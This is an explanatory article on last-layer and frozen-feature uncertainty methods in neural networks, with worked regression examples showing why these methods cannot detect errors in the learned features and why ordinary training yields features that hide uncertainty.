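# Can last-layer uncertainty detect errors in a neural network's learned features?

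## What is frozen-feature uncertainty and why is it used?

Frozen-feature uncertainty is an estimate of how much to trust a neural network's prediction. Nearly all of the network's weights are treated as known and fixed at their trained values, so the only uncertainty included is in how the final layer should combine the numbers that the rest of the network produces. Engineers use these estimates to decide which cases a person should handle instead of a classifier, or which examples are worth paying someone to label. They are popular largely because they take very little computation.

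A neural network that makes predictions has two parts, a feature map and a last layer. The feature map turns an input x, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a vector of numbers φ(x). These numbers are called features, and the vector is often called a representation. The last layer, or readout, turns φ(x) into a prediction, usually by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. A classifier computes one such weighted sum per class and converts the sums into probabilities with the softmax function. A weighted sum of raw pixels would classify photographs very poorly, so the feature map has to transform the inputs until a weighted sum is enough. The feature map holds almost all of the weights in a modern network.

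### Uncertainty about weights

The usual way to reason about what a model has failed to learn is Bayesian. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) describes this as starting with a prior over candidate predictors and updating it with data. For a network, the prior is a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The posterior is the distribution after Bayes' rule has shifted probability towards weights that predict the data well. To predict, one averages the network's outputs over the posterior. The more these outputs differ between plausible weights for a given input, the more uncertain the answer is.

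That disagreement is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced by more data or a better model. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If the coin is bent and has never been tossed, they also have epistemic uncertainty about the odds.

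Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the features. For example, a house-price model might leave out location. If two identical houses in different towns sell for different prices, the difference is noise to this model, and more sales data can't remove it. If location is added as a feature, the model can learn the difference. Frozen-feature methods fix the features before estimating uncertainty, so their split between the two kinds depends on which features were fixed.

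A Bayesian last layer puts a probability distribution over the last-layer weights and uses single fixed values for all the earlier ones. It requires much less computation than putting a prior on every weight in the network. With a prior on every weight, nobody can compute the posterior exactly except for the simplest networks, and good approximations are computationally demanding.

### Bayesian linear regression on features

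For a numerical target, the last-layer posterior has an exact formula. Suppose that the target is y = wᵀφ(x) + ε, where w is the vector of last-layer weights and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The prior is w ~ N(0, α²I), which makes each weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation α. Stack the features of the N training inputs as the rows of a matrix Φ, and their targets in a vector Y. The posterior over w, which Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, set out in full, is then Gaussian, with covariance and mean

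S = (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/α²)⁻¹

w̄ = SΦᵀY/σ²

For a new input x the model predicts a Gaussian with mean w̄ᵀφ(x) and variance

φ(x)ᵀSφ(x) + σ²

The matrix ΦᵀΦ is large along directions in feature space that the training inputs covered often and small along directions they hardly covered. Dividing it by σ² gives the data less weight when the labels are noisy. The term I/α² comes from the prior and keeps the variance finite where there are no data. S is the inverse of the sum of these two terms, so it is large in directions where the data poorly determine the weights. The product φ(x)ᵀSφ(x) gives the resulting uncertainty for the input x, which is the epistemic part of the prediction's variance. The last term, σ², is the aleatoric part, which is the same for every input and doesn't shrink with more data. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (Fiedler and Lucia,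 2023) treats the first term alone as the variance of the underlying function and the sum of the two as the variance of the observed target.

For example, if there are two features, α and σ are both 1, and all 100 training inputs have features (1, 0), then S is diagonal with entries 1/101 and 1. A new input with features (1, 0) has an epistemic variance of about 0.01. An input with features (0, 1), a direction absent from the training data, has a variance of 1, the same as under the prior. An input with features (3, 0) has a variance of about 0.09, because the variance grows with the square of the distance from the origin, even along a direction that appears in the training data.

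The input x enters the variance only through φ(x), so two inputs with the same features get the same variance, however different they are. The targets Y do not appear in S. They affect the mean, but they affect the variance only if someone uses them to choose σ² and α². Together, these facts lead to a proof that some errors have no effect on the epistemic term.

### The family of methods

The neural-linear model is the most direct use of these formulas. One trains a network in the ordinary way, removes its last layer, and runs Bayesian linear regression on the remaining features. Ober and Rasmussen follow a recipe that Jasper Snoek and colleagues used in 2015 for Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which setting of an expensive experiment to try next. They choose the noise and prior variances by the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the training targets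 after averaging over w. They also note that ordinary training does not encourage the network to learn features that are useful for uncertainty away from the data. One remedy is to train the feature map itself on the marginal likelihood. Fiedler and Lucia found a way to do this by gradient descent without inverting a matrix at every step. Even then, training produces a single feature map, and the model computes its uncertainty at prediction time with that map fixed.

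Classifiers need an approximation because the exact formula doesn't hold with a softmax. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) made last-layer Laplace the default in its software library. This method starts from the trained last-layer weights and measures how sharply the training loss curves upward around them. It then centers a Gaussian on those weights, with the inverse of that curvature as its covariance. If the loss is fairly flat, many other weights would have fit the data about as well, so the Gaussian is wide. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes the result as this Gaussian multiplied by an infinitely narrow spike for every earlier weight, which expresses the frozen-feature assumption. In the regression case above, the loss is exactly quadratic in w, with curvature ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/α², so the Laplace method returns the same S.

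Both of those methods add uncertainty after training. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) instead learns w̄ and S by gradient descent at the same time as the features. For regression, the objective rewards a high probability for each target under the mean prediction and subtracts a penalty of φ(x)ᵀSφ(x)/(2σ²) at each training input. That penalty alone would drive S to zero, but a further term, whose weight falls as the dataset grows, prevents this by penalizing the distribution for moving away from the prior. The uncertainty calculation therefore has some influence on the features during training, though at test time they are as fixed as in the neural-linear model. The same method also works on features that someone else trained earlier. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) points out that the classifier version can express uncertainty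 only around decision boundaries that are straight lines (or flat planes) in the learned features.

An ensemble can estimate uncertainty without an explicit posterior. A deep ensemble trains several whole networks from different random starts and measures uncertainty by their disagreement, while a last-layer ensemble varies only the last layer. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) uses a last-layer ensemble as a baseline, with 16 classification heads on one frozen image network with 768 features. Each head starts from its own random weights, and the ensemble averages their probabilities. The paper suggests that the heads may end up close to one another. This is to be expected because the training loss of a linear classifier on fixed features is convex, meaning it has no separate local minima, so training moves every head toward the same minimum loss wherever it starts. Other designs do more to encourage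 diversity. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes "shallow ensembles" for simulating atoms, in which the training loss scores the mean and variance of the members together, so training directly shapes their spread.

Distance and density scores measure how close φ(x) lies to the features of the training data, without using a distribution over weights. Gillis and Trappenberg describe two examples. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification measures the distance from φ(x) to the centre of each class, and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training features and treats low density as epistemic uncertainty. People mostly use these scores to flag out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. Both methods also constrain the feature map during training to keep it sensitive to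 changes in the input, which suggests that their designers did not trust ordinary features to stay sensitive.

These scores are more closely related to the regression formula than they appear. With a weak prior, S is roughly σ²(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, and φ(x)ᵀSφ(x) becomes a squared distance from the origin, measured relative to the spread of the training features in each direction. All these methods therefore base their estimates on where φ(x) falls relative to the training features, and none includes a term for the possibility that φ mapped the input to the wrong place.

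### Why people use it

The most obvious advantage of frozen-feature uncertainty is speed. The network already computes φ(x) to make a prediction, and the variance then takes one small matrix product. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) uses 64 features, so the extra computation is negligible compared with the rest of the network. The method does not require running the network many times with different sampled weights, and for regression the result is exact given the features.

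Building S also takes little computation. With N training points and r features, the time is on the order of Nr² + r³, according to *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026). The matching calculation over all p weights of the network takes on the order of N³ + N²p, which is infeasible when N and p are in the millions. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compares last-layer and all-layer uncertainty on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are favourable. Computing uncertainty from the last layer took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes for all layers.

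Perhaps the main appeal of these methods today is that most of them work on a model someone else has already trained. They require only access to φ(x) and some labelled examples. Harrison and colleagues used the final-layer output of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, as features for classifying film reviews, and trained Bayesian last layers on between 10 and 25,000 reviews. With few examples, their probabilities were clearly better calibrated than those of an ordinary small network trained on the same features. In a calibrated model, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Very few groups could train another model of that size, let alone the five commonly used in a deep ensemble.

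Fiedler and Lucia call the Bayesian last layer a promising compromise between tractability and expressiveness. That seems a fair description of the engineering, but the compromise may give up something a user needs, depending on where the network's mistakes come from.

### Two places for a mistake

Suppose a company has trained an image network to sort photographs into animals and vehicles, and now wants to reuse it to tell cats from dogs. It keeps the feature map and trains a new last layer on labelled photographs of pets. The original task didn't require distinguishing one furry animal from another, so the features encode fur and four legs, and a tabby and a terrier have almost identical φ(x). Whatever weights the last layer has, it will give the two animals almost the same score. The resulting mistakes are representation errors, which are wrong predictions that no choice of last-layer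 weights would correct across all the relevant inputs, because the features lack or distort the information needed. The definition refers to all the relevant inputs because some choice of weights would nearly always correct a single misjudged photograph, but would get other photographs wrong.

Now suppose the features capture muzzle length and ear shape, but the labelled dogs were all large. The new last layer relies on size and classifies a chihuahua as a cat. This is a readout error, a wrong prediction that better last-layer weights on the same features would correct. Training on labelled photographs of small dogs would provide those weights. A posterior over w is well suited to detecting this kind of error because the feature vectors of small dogs point in a direction that the training data barely covered, which makes φ(x)ᵀSφ(x) large.

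Statisticians call the first situation misspecification, meaning that the true function lies outside the set of functions the model can express. The regression formulas assume that some w makes wᵀφ(x) correct apart from noise, but no such w exists when the features cannot separate cats from dogs. The formulas still give a small epistemic variance when thousands of labelled pets share one spot in feature space, because those pets make ΦᵀΦ large there. If half of them are cats and half are dogs, the classifier will report odds near even, but its uncertainty will look like chance variation among the animals, much as the effect of the missing location looked like chance variation in the house prices. If most of them are cats, the classifier will confidently call the terrier a cat.

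Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Gillis and Trappenberg list ignoring epistemic uncertainty in the features as an inherited limitation of last-layer Laplace. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues argue that Bayesian last layers underestimate epistemic uncertainty for the same reason. Wilson and colleagues interpret their experiments as a sign that this uncertainty lies in how a network uses its features rather than in the features themselves. Features can also be wrong even when there is little uncertainty about them, so a more basic question is whether an uncertainty estimate that takes φ(x) as given can ever reveal a mistake in φ.

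## Which errors can it not see, even in principle?

Some mistakes in a feature map can never show up in any uncertainty estimate computed from φ(x). Others could, but the formula for S leaves out the evidence that would reveal them. A problem small enough to work out by hand has examples of both.

Each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1. The target is y = x₂ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. All 100 training points have x₁ = x₂, so the training data don't show which number affects y. Suppose the feature map keeps only x₁, so φ(x) = x₁, and the single last-layer weight w has the prior N(0, 1). The noise level is known.

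Every squared feature equals 1, so ΦᵀΦ = 100 and S = 1/(100/0.01 + 1) = 1/10,001. The posterior mean of w is about 1.00. At the new input (1, −1), the true value is −1, but the model predicts 1.00, with an epistemic standard deviation of √S, or about 0.01. With noise included, the predictive standard deviation is about 0.10, so the true value is about 20 standard deviations from the prediction.

If the feature map keeps both numbers, so that φ(x) = (x₁, x₂), the features of the same 100 points all lie on the line through (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the new input (1, −1) is perpendicular to that line. The data contain no information about the weights in that direction. With the same prior on each weight, the variance at the new input therefore stays at its prior value of 1² + (−1)² = 2, a standard deviation of 1.41. The prediction is now 0, which is still wrong, but by less than one standard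 deviation, and a user would know not to rely on it.

### Inputs with the same features

If φ(x) = φ(x′), then every score computed from the features is the same at x and x′. For example, if φ(x) = x₁, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have the feature 1. The model is right about the first and badly wrong about the second, but no threshold on such a score can flag the second without also flagging the first. This is true of all these methods, from the Laplace variance to the density scores, whatever formula they use and however much data it is fitted to.

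Exact ties are rare in a network with hundreds of real-valued features, so it matters what happens when φ(x) and φ(x′) are merely close. For Bayesian linear regression there is a simple bound. Write s(x) for the epistemic standard deviation, and S^(1/2) for the symmetric matrix whose square is S. Then

s(x) = √(φ(x)ᵀSφ(x)) = ‖S^(1/2)φ(x)‖

By the triangle inequality, the lengths of two vectors differ by no more than the length of the difference between them. Therefore

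|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ ‖S^(1/2)(φ(x) − φ(x′))‖ ≤ α‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

The last step follows from the formula S⁻¹ = ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/α². The data term ΦᵀΦ/σ² is nonnegative in every direction, so S⁻¹ is at least 1/α² in every direction. S is then at most α², so S^(1/2) stretches a vector by at most a factor of α.

If α = 1, the tabby's epistemic standard deviation is 0.01, and the terrier's features are 0.05 away from the tabby's, then the terrier's epistemic standard deviation is at most 0.06. This bound depends on the scale of the features, because multiplying them all by ten also multiplies the distance by ten. It also applies only to the linear-Gaussian case. A density score with a very narrow peak can change much more over the same distance, although it too must give equal scores to inputs with equal features.

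Near-ties of this kind may explain some poor results in practice. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, tested two methods that put a Gaussian process on top of learned features. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a kernel, which specifies how strongly the function's values at any two inputs vary together. They trained the models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the models' uncertainty could distinguish these from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. One method, SV-DKL, classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.498, no better than guessing. With a feature map built to roughly preserve distances between inputs, its AUROC was 0.959. The same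 change raised the other method's AUROC from 0.876 to 0.958. The two feature maps also had different architectures, so the distance constraint may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the 0.498 shows that a feature map can support accurate classification even when the uncertainty score computed from it can't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

### Large residuals do not raise the variance

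A poor feature map often makes the model fit its own training labels badly, leaving large residuals (the gaps between labels and predictions). When the noise variance is known, these residuals do not affect the epistemic variance φ(x)ᵀSφ(x), because S does not depend on the labels. In *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) call this independence from the labels a property of the Gaussian distribution. Their remark applies here because Bayesian linear regression on fixed features is a Gaussian process with kernel α²φ(x)ᵀφ(x′). Replacing all 100 labels in the example with random numbers would leave the epistemic standard deviation at 0.01.

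In the example so far, x₁ predicted every label perfectly apart from noise, so the labels gave no evidence that a feature was missing. Now suppose that x₂ = −x₁ in 10 of the 100 training points. With φ(x) = x₁, the best slope is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. Ignoring noise, the predictions are off by 0.2 on 90 points and by 1.8 on the other 10. These errors are strong evidence that something is missing from the features, but the epistemic standard deviation remains 0.01.

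In practice, people usually estimate the noise variance from the data, and then the residuals do affect the uncertainty. Their mean square is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² + 0.1² = 0.37, which gives a noise standard deviation of about 0.61 instead of the true 0.1. The error bars are now equally wide everywhere, so they are too wide for inputs the model handles well, such as (1, 1), where the error is 0.2, and too narrow for inputs it gets wrong, such as (1, −1), where the error is 1.8. Almost all of this uncertainty counts as aleatoric, so a user may think nothing can be done about it, even though the same 100 labels are enough to fix the problem if the features include x₂. The prediction at (1, −1) is then about −1.00, with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.03.

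Rasmussen and Williams show the same effect with a smooth curve. They generated data from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 1, meaning that the function changes noticeably over a distance of about one unit, and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They then fitted a model with the length-scale set to 3, which is too smooth to follow the data. The best-fitting noise level rose to 0.89, almost nine times the true value, because the model treated the curve's real variation as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the correct length-scale. So the misfit can be detected from the data, but only by comparing the model with an alternative, which a frozen feature map does not provide.

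A more Bayesian approach is to treat the overall scale of the variance as unknown. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, call it a "somewhat disappointing feature" of Gaussian processes that the predictive covariance ignores the training observations. In their alternative, the labels multiply the covariance by

(ν + β − 2)/(ν + n − 2)

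where n is the number of training points, ν controls how heavy the tails of the distribution are, and β measures how surprising the labels are under the assumed kernel. If the kernel is right, β is n on average and the factor is close to 1. In the example with ten mismatched points, β is about 3,700, so with ν = 5 the factor is about 36. The epistemic standard deviation therefore grows sixfold, from 0.01 to 0.06. But this is a single number that multiplies the variance at every input. It can indicate that the model fits badly overall, but not where.

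Many networks have a second output that predicts the noise variance separately for each input. If it worked perfectly it could put the wide error bars in the right place, though they would still have the wrong label. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, an argument that current epistemic estimates are "fundamentally incomplete", give the expected value of this learned variance as

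(f(x) − f̂(x))² + σ²(x)

where f is the true function, f̂ is the model's mean prediction and σ²(x) is the true noise variance. The squared error of the mean prediction thus goes into the noise estimate. When the noise output also reads φ(x), even this misplaced warning loses its location. It receives the feature 1 for both (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the best it can do is 0.61 for each. A method such as DEUP, which trains a second model to predict the first one's errors, can use the residuals directly, but the second model also needs inputs that distinguish the good cases from the bad.

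For classifiers, the labels do affect the last-layer variance, but the variance shrinks as the evidence against the features grows. The curvature used in the Laplace method includes a factor p(1 − p) for each training point, where p is the predicted probability of a class. This factor is largest when p is one half. Suppose the 100 training points have class labels instead of numbers, and the model is logistic regression on x₁ with the same prior. If x₁ predicts every label correctly, the epistemic standard deviation of the score that the model converts into a probability is about 0.49. It falls to 0.29 with ten contradictory labels and to 0.20 with fifty. The predicted probabilities do move towards one half, so the predictions become less confident overall, even though the part of the uncertainty labelled epistemic shrinks.

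### More data makes the model surer of the wrong answer

With φ(x) = x₁ and no mismatched points, the epistemic standard deviation is roughly σ/√N. It is 0.01 with 100 training points and 0.001 with 10,000, while the error at (1, −1) is 2 in both cases. The same thing happens with any fixed number of features, provided the training data cover every direction in feature space at least a little. Let C be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the training inputs and c its smallest eigenvalue, which measures the coverage in the least-covered direction. Then

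φ(x)ᵀSφ(x) ≤ σ²‖φ(x)‖²/(Nc)

If c stays above zero as N grows, the epistemic variance goes to zero at every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set. van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this with SNGP, a method that approximates a Gaussian process with a finite set of random features. They used a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training data. After 1,000 training points, SNGP's uncertainty was very high inside the gap. After 1 million points from the same distribution, still with none in the gap, its uncertainty there was indistinguishable from that in regions with data.

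This narrowing is harmful under misspecification because the model does not contain the truth, so the posterior can't narrow around it. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that, as the data grow, the posterior concentrates on the parameter value θ* whose predictions are closest to the true distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For linear regression with a fixed noise level, θ* is the least-squares fit, so in the example with 10% mismatched points, the posterior for the slope narrows around 0.8. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) reached a similar conclusion for models with infinitely many parameters, so a richer posterior does not help if the truth still lies some distance outside the model.

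Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that when the model is wrong, the posterior generally gives the wrong amount of uncertainty even about θ* itself. A Bayesian 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the model is correct and there is plenty of data, the set also contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated experiments. Near θ*, the posterior is approximately Gaussian with covariance V⁻¹/n, where V is the curvature of the Kullback-Leibler divergence at θ*. The estimate itself varies from one dataset to another with covariance V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n (the sandwich formula), where J is the average outer product of the score (the gradient of the log-likelihood) with itself. The two covariances agree when the model is correct, because then J = V, but they can differ by any amount when it is wrong.

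Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model that assumes a variance of 1 for data whose true variance is σ². The model's credible interval for the mean has a half-width of z/√n, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, but the correct half-width is zσ/√n. If σ is 3, the 95% interval contains the mean only about 49% of the time. If σ is well below 1, the interval is much too wide and almost always contains the mean. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) summarizes the result by saying that the real coverage can be "arbitrarily far from the advertised level".

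The same calculation applies to the slope of 0.8. Suppose each training point independently has a 10% chance of being mismatched, and the noise level is set to its true value of 0.1. The posterior standard deviation of the slope is 0.01, but the slope varies between datasets of 100 points with a standard deviation of about 0.06. A 95% credible interval would therefore contain 0.8 only about a quarter of the time. The sandwich formula would correct this by widening the interval to roughly 0.8 ± 0.12. That interval would be a good estimate of the best slope for these features, but it does not come close to including −1, the correct value at (1, −1).

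Jiménez and colleagues make a related point about uncertainty estimates in general, using the bias-variance decomposition. For squared error, the expected loss at an input x splits into three terms:

σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²]

Here f̄ is the average prediction over many training sets and random starts, and the terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. The disagreement between plausible models corresponds to the variance. The bias is also epistemic, since a better model could reduce it, but all the plausible models may share it, and then their disagreement does not reflect it. For example, with φ(x) = x₁, every value of w in the posterior gives nearly the same wrong answer at (1, −1).

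One experiment measured the size of this effect using a one-dimensional function that oscillates quickly with little noise on the left and changes slowly with a lot of noise on the right. On the left, a deep ensemble failed to follow the oscillations, its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low, and its noise estimate was much too high. Averaged over the test set, the ensemble's predictions differed from the true function by 0.147 with 100 training points and 0.100 with 500. Its epistemic variance was 0.007 and 0.004, which corresponds to standard deviations of roughly 0.08 and 0.06. Frozen features are therefore only one cause of this problem, because training could change all the weights in these networks, and the bias came mostly from regularization, meaning the various ways in which training discourages complicated functions.

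The Gaussian process in the same experiment is closer to the frozen case because, once its kernel is chosen, it amounts to linear regression on fixed features. Its bias fell only from 0.194 to 0.172, the smallest relative improvement of any method tested, and its epistemic variance was 0.008 at both sizes.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds in safety-critical applications. This is a reasonable warning that something may be missing, but their own results don't support it as a literal rule. With 100 training points, the Laplace method applied to the whole network had an average epistemic variance of 4.2 and an average bias of only 0.13. An estimate can leave out the bias entirely and still be far too large for other reasons. Their advice to check for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, is easier to defend. Held-out data would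 expose the missing feature in the example with mismatched points. In the original version, where x₁ always equals x₂, the model would fit held-out data from the same distribution perfectly, and only someone who knew the subject could say that x₂ might matter.

This problem arises in practice in simulations of atoms, where researchers often fit fast linear models to the results of slow quantum calculations. These calculations have almost no noise, so nearly all of the remaining error is misfit. Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, find that standard Bayesian regression significantly underestimates the uncertainty in this setting, and that its parameter uncertainties vanish as the data grow. They show that a posterior should be wide enough to cover every training point, because otherwise the expected error on new data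 diverges as the noise goes to zero. To cover the ten mismatched points, the posterior would have to include slopes near −1 as well as slopes near 1. The range of predictions at (1, −1) would then include the truth, which is an improvement, but the range at (1, 1) would be just as wide. Without any mismatched points, a slope of 1 already covers all the training data, so the correction has no effect.

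### Four kinds of feature fault

A feature map can send an input to a place already occupied by very different ones. van Amersfoort and colleagues show this for a network that learned to separate two clusters of points in a plane. Its feature map squashed the plane almost onto a single line, so a point from an empty part of the plane landed on top of one of the clusters. No score computed from the frozen features can flag that point. If the training data contain both kinds of input with different labels, the conflict will raise the estimated noise, but if they contain only one kind, the error leaves no trace.

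When the features omit something the target depends on, such as the location of a house or x₂ in the example, the whole feature map is at fault, and every pair of inputs that differ only in that respect becomes a merged pair. Frozen-feature uncertainty is no better at detecting this, but a person is more likely to notice it, because the missing quantity usually varies within the training data and makes the residuals large. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) describes a road that splits in two. A driving model that assumes a Gaussian output predicts the average of the two directions and steers between them, and its epistemic uncertainty does not capture the danger. The paper attributes this to the Gaussian assumption, but if the car's destination determines the right branch, the cause could equally be features that omit the destination.

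A feature map can distort distances without losing information. Suppose the map in the original example is φ(x) = (x₁, x₂/20). The last layer could still compute the right answer with the weights (0, 20), but the prior makes a weight of 20 extremely unlikely. At (1, −1) the prediction is about 0.99 and the epistemic standard deviation is 0.10, compared with 1.41 when x₂ had its full size. The truth is about 14 predictive standard deviations away. The triangle-inequality bound allows little more uncertainty than this, since the features of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are only 0.1 apart. By the strict definition, this is a readout error, because better weights exist, but the uncertainty estimate is nearly as misleading as if x₂ were missing. The opposite distortion, exaggerating an unimportant difference, causes false alarms.

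Features can also hold the right information in a form that a linear last layer cannot use. Suppose the target is the product x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are each ±1, and 100 training points are spread evenly over the four combinations. No weights on (x₁, x₂) do better than predicting 0 everywhere. Every prediction is then off by 1, but the epistemic standard deviation is only 0.014 if the noise level is known to be 0.1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a constraint that stops different inputs from merging by keeping distances in feature space roughly proportional to distances between inputs. It would not help here because the four inputs are already well separated.

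In the remaining kind of fault, the features contain the needed information at a reasonable scale, but the last layer misuses it. With φ(x) = (x₁, x₂), for example, the posterior mean gives x₁ and x₂ equal weight because the training data never separated them. The epistemic standard deviation of 1.41 is a clear warning and shows where another label would help. A single label of −1 at (1, −1) would move the prediction from 0 to about −1.00 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.10. Frozen-feature methods are often good at detecting this kind of error, which probably accounts for much of their practical success. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2020 finding by Kristiadi and colleagues that even a minimal Bayesian treatment of the last layer reduces overconfidence in a common type of network.

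Last-layer uncertainty methods do not always detect wrong weights in the last layer. For example, systematically wrong training labels can produce wrong weights along a direction that the training data covered well, and the variance along that direction will still be small.

### Does a flexible network avoid the problem?

The universal approximation theorem states that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, so misspecification might seem to be a worry only for simpler models. Jiménez and colleagues accept that the approximation error, the gap between the truth and the best function a model can express, vanishes for such networks. They see more need to study estimation bias, the gap between that best function and what training produces on average.

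Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, give the Bayesian form of the argument. They define a model's support as the range of datasets to which it gives some probability. They prefer very flexible models with sensible priors because, if the support is large and the prior favours reasonable functions, the posterior can contract around the true solution even when that solution is complicated. They also say that a model with truncated support will converge to a wrong solution, and give the example of a straight line, which can't represent a quadratic function.

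Kato and colleagues doubt that the theorem helps much in practice. It guarantees that good weights exist, but not that training will find them, and the network might need exponentially many units. They also note that an ensemble's members usually come from the same class of models, so their disagreement leaves out anything that class cannot express. In Kato and colleagues' reading of the literature, the most common case is that the model is misspecified and researchers unintentionally ignore the misspecification.

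The objection is even weaker for a frozen feature map, because the theorem concerns a network whose weights can all change. Once the feature map φ is fixed, the model can express only functions of the form wᵀφ(x), however many weights went into computing φ. With 768 features, it can match arbitrary targets on at most 768 inputs. If training produced a worse feature map than the architecture allows, the resulting error is estimation bias for the whole network. Freezing the map turns it into approximation error for the last-layer model, because the better map is no longer available. In Wilson and Izmailov's terms, the full network may have large support, but a posterior over w has the truncated support of a linear model.

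The objection is stronger if we consider how the feature map was chosen. Someone trained it on this task, or a similar one, until a linear last layer worked well, so on inputs like the training data the true function is often close to some wᵀφ(x). The bias that remains as data accumulate is then small enough to matter little. This is a reason to worry less about misspecification on familiar inputs, but we can't tell from it which unfamiliar inputs have the same features as familiar ones. Approximation error is an average over some distribution of inputs, so a small error on the training distribution doesn't rule out large errors elsewhere. In the original example, φ(x) = x₁ has no approximation error on the training distribution, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, yet the prediction at (1, −1) is wrong by 2.

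Not every fixed feature map discards information. Rasmussen and Williams note that the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for Gaussian processes, is equivalent to linear regression on an infinite number of fixed features. No two different inputs have the same features under this kernel, and the model's uncertainty returns to the prior level far from the data. But the kernel measures distance between raw inputs, which means little for photographs. Wilson and colleagues give theoretical support for the last layer, but they derived it for randomly initialized networks. Such networks have not been trained to ignore anything, so the result does not directly address this problem. In a trained network, how much of the input survives in φ(x) depends on what the training objective rewarded the network for keeping.

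## Why does ordinary training produce features that hide uncertainty?

A training loss compares predictions with labels at the training inputs and has no term for how the features behave elsewhere. But the features at an unfamiliar input determine whether last-layer weights that all fit the training data can give different predictions there. Epistemic variance is large only if those weights do give different predictions.

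Suppose all the training inputs lie near the two ends of an interval. A feature ψ(x) that is zero near both ends and rises to 1 in the middle has a column of zeros in Φ. The data therefore carry no information about its weight, which keeps its prior variance α². As a result, ψ adds α²ψ(x)² to the epistemic variance in the middle, where a user would want a warning. But removing ψ doesn't change any prediction on the training data, so the loss is the same with or without it.

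### Three ways to train the features

*Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues, 2020) examined the three usual objectives for training a neural-linear model's features. It found that none of them reliably made the model more uncertain in a gap between two regions of data than inside those regions.

Maximum likelihood training finds the weights that make the training labels most probable. It neither encourages nor discourages a feature like ψ, so whether the network has one depends on its random starting weights. Small networks consistently failed to express uncertainty in the gap. Larger networks expressed it from some random starts, but not most.

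The most common objective adds a penalty on large weights:

log N(y; Φw, σ²I) − γ‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for the network's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Building ψ takes nonzero weights and doesn't improve the fit, so the penalty favours removing it. In a one-dimensional problem with γ = 10, functions that Thakur and colleagues drew from the prior hardly varied in the gap, and the posterior was almost as certain there as it was near the data. The log-likelihood on held-out data from the same distribution was nearly the same with and without the penalty, and very slightly better for the overconfident model, so someone tuning γ in the usual way could easily choose the worse model.

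The marginal likelihood does not fix this problem, even though it averages over w instead of picking a single value. It depends on the features only through the matrix α²ΦΦᵀ + σ²I, and Φ contains only the features of the training inputs, so adding ψ leaves the matrix unchanged.

Thakur and colleagues also argue that, without a weight penalty, this objective inflates the features of networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. If we multiply every feature by c and divide every last-layer weight by c, the predictions stay the same. The smaller weights are more probable under the prior, so the objective should keep improving as c grows. A penalty would stop the growth, but it would also discourage diverse features, as before.

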